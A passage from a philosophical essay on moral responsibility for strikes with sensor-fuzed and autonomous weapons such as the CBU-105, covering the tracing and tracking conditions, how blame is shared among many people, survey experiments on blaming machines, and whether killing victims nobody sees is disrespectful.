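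Learned profiles can fail the tracking condition without anyone noticing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It seemed to work very well, but it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A classifier that relies on mud to recognise army lorries would have the same fault.

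Someone can meet the tracing condition even if nobody understands such a classifier, because responsibility can be traced to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink. An officer who puts an untested classifier into service is in a similar position. A responsibility gap would arise only if thorough tests had given no sign of the fault, and the harm would then resemble the destruction of a well-built bridge by a flood.

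A more likely failure is that some people have the necessary knowledge while others feel responsible. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility without knowing the limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard such a weapon as outside meaningful human control. One example is the testing office that never tells the crew about the error rate, although the office would be to blame in that case.

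Meeting both conditions does not make an attack right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it. A commander in C who did not care what was on the road would meet the conditions more easily than one who did, because the weapon would be doing what the indifferent commander wanted.

### Whether sharing blame reduces it

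A CBU-105 strike depends on designers, testers, planners, the aircrew and whoever reported the column. Ignorance or a lack of alternatives can reduce a person's blame, but the number of other people at fault does not. If two people each fail to check that a gun is unloaded before a child picks it up, each is as much to blame as if they alone had failed to check. Maximilian Kiener has similarly argued that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, since many people can be responsible for the same harm.

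Even when everyone involved does a reasonable job, their combined work can still kill someone. Robillard attributes such cases to the blind spots of any large group, and would judge a weapon's software like an office of people following the same procedures. This view focuses on the organisation, which can change its procedures even when no individual deserves punishment.

Sharing responsibility can also make people less careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person solely responsible for spotting lorries notices one 70 per cent of the time. If three people share that responsibility and each relies on the others, each might notice it only 20 per cent of the time. The chance that nobody notices the lorry then rises from 30 to 51 per cent (0.8³).

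In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing ethical risk to be that commanders will use such systems as an excuse to give up their responsibility for judgement. One remedy is to assign the duty to a particular person. Australian military doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has. Sparrow objects that this risks punishing officers for what they could not control. This objection is weak if the duty is to find out the error rate and have someone look at the road, since a commander can usually do both.

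Blame is only one part of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which means recognising one's duties beforehand. After the careful crew's strike, nobody is culpable, but the crew can still explain its decision to the family, and the government can publish the sensor's error rate. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. This is easier to accept for a gap in culpability if people have met the other kinds of responsibility.

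### Whom people blame in experiments

In James Igoe Walsh's survey experiment for *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), participants still held political and military leaders responsible when forces used autonomous weapons, along with the designers and programmers. This fits the view that a new kind of weapon increases the number of people to blame.

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues presented a dilemma in three surveys. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or to cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. About 72 per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI system, and 51 per cent about the drone. Among these participants, more than 80 per cent thought the strike should go ahead, whichever of the three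 was deciding. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as more a part of the military chain of command.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested Sparrow's example on people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Many participants were willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. If Robillard is right, they were blaming something that cannot be morally responsible, and excusing people as a result.

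In Malle's and Kneer's studies, the machine weighed up a situation and made a decision, which probably encourages people to treat it as an agent. A better test for sensor-fuzed munitions would describe the same lorry driver's death to every participant but vary whether a person aimed at the lorry, a heat sensor matched it or a classifier recognised it. It could also vary whether the crew had just looked at the road.

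### Victims whom nobody saw

In all three versions of the column case, nobody sees the victims. Even in version A, the operator sees only vehicles. A T-72 tank has a crew of three, so an attack on twelve T-72s endangers 36 people whom the attackers may never see.

Some philosophers think this is wrong in itself. Simpson and Müller trace the idea to Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at that person "as a subject". The victim should be able to recognise the attitude behind the act and see that it is directed at them. A tank crew arguably can, because the attackers want to destroy the tank for what its crew is doing with it. The lorry driver cannot, but neither can a civilian killed by a stray shell.

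Sparrow later developed the point in *Robots and respect*. He concedes that the strongest form of the objection depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the weapon is only a means people use to kill, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, though he still thinks the objection is enough to justify a ban. A published response, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. The response seems right for the CBU-105, because the warhead is plainly a means, and the gunners of an ordinary howitzer rarely see their victims either.

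Simpson and Müller also expect the sense of disrespect to fade as robots become familiar, as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. This argument is weak because people can get used to things that are wrong. Their comparison with artillery is better, but it shows only that killing unseen people with a sensor-guided weapon is no worse than killing them with artillery.

Seeing the victims matters more as a way of avoiding mistakes. A person who looks may notice a white flag or a family, although someone glancing at a column from the air will often miss both. People near Hajjah told of a family in a military truck, and a pilot could easily have overlooked them too.

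The versions also differ in what the attackers can later tell the relatives. In A, the crew can tell a tank gunner's parents that it saw this column and explain why it attacked. If the crew looked carefully, it can tell the lorry driver's family that it saw no lorry and knew how large a risk it was taking. In C, the crew can tell either family only that something on the road matched a description.
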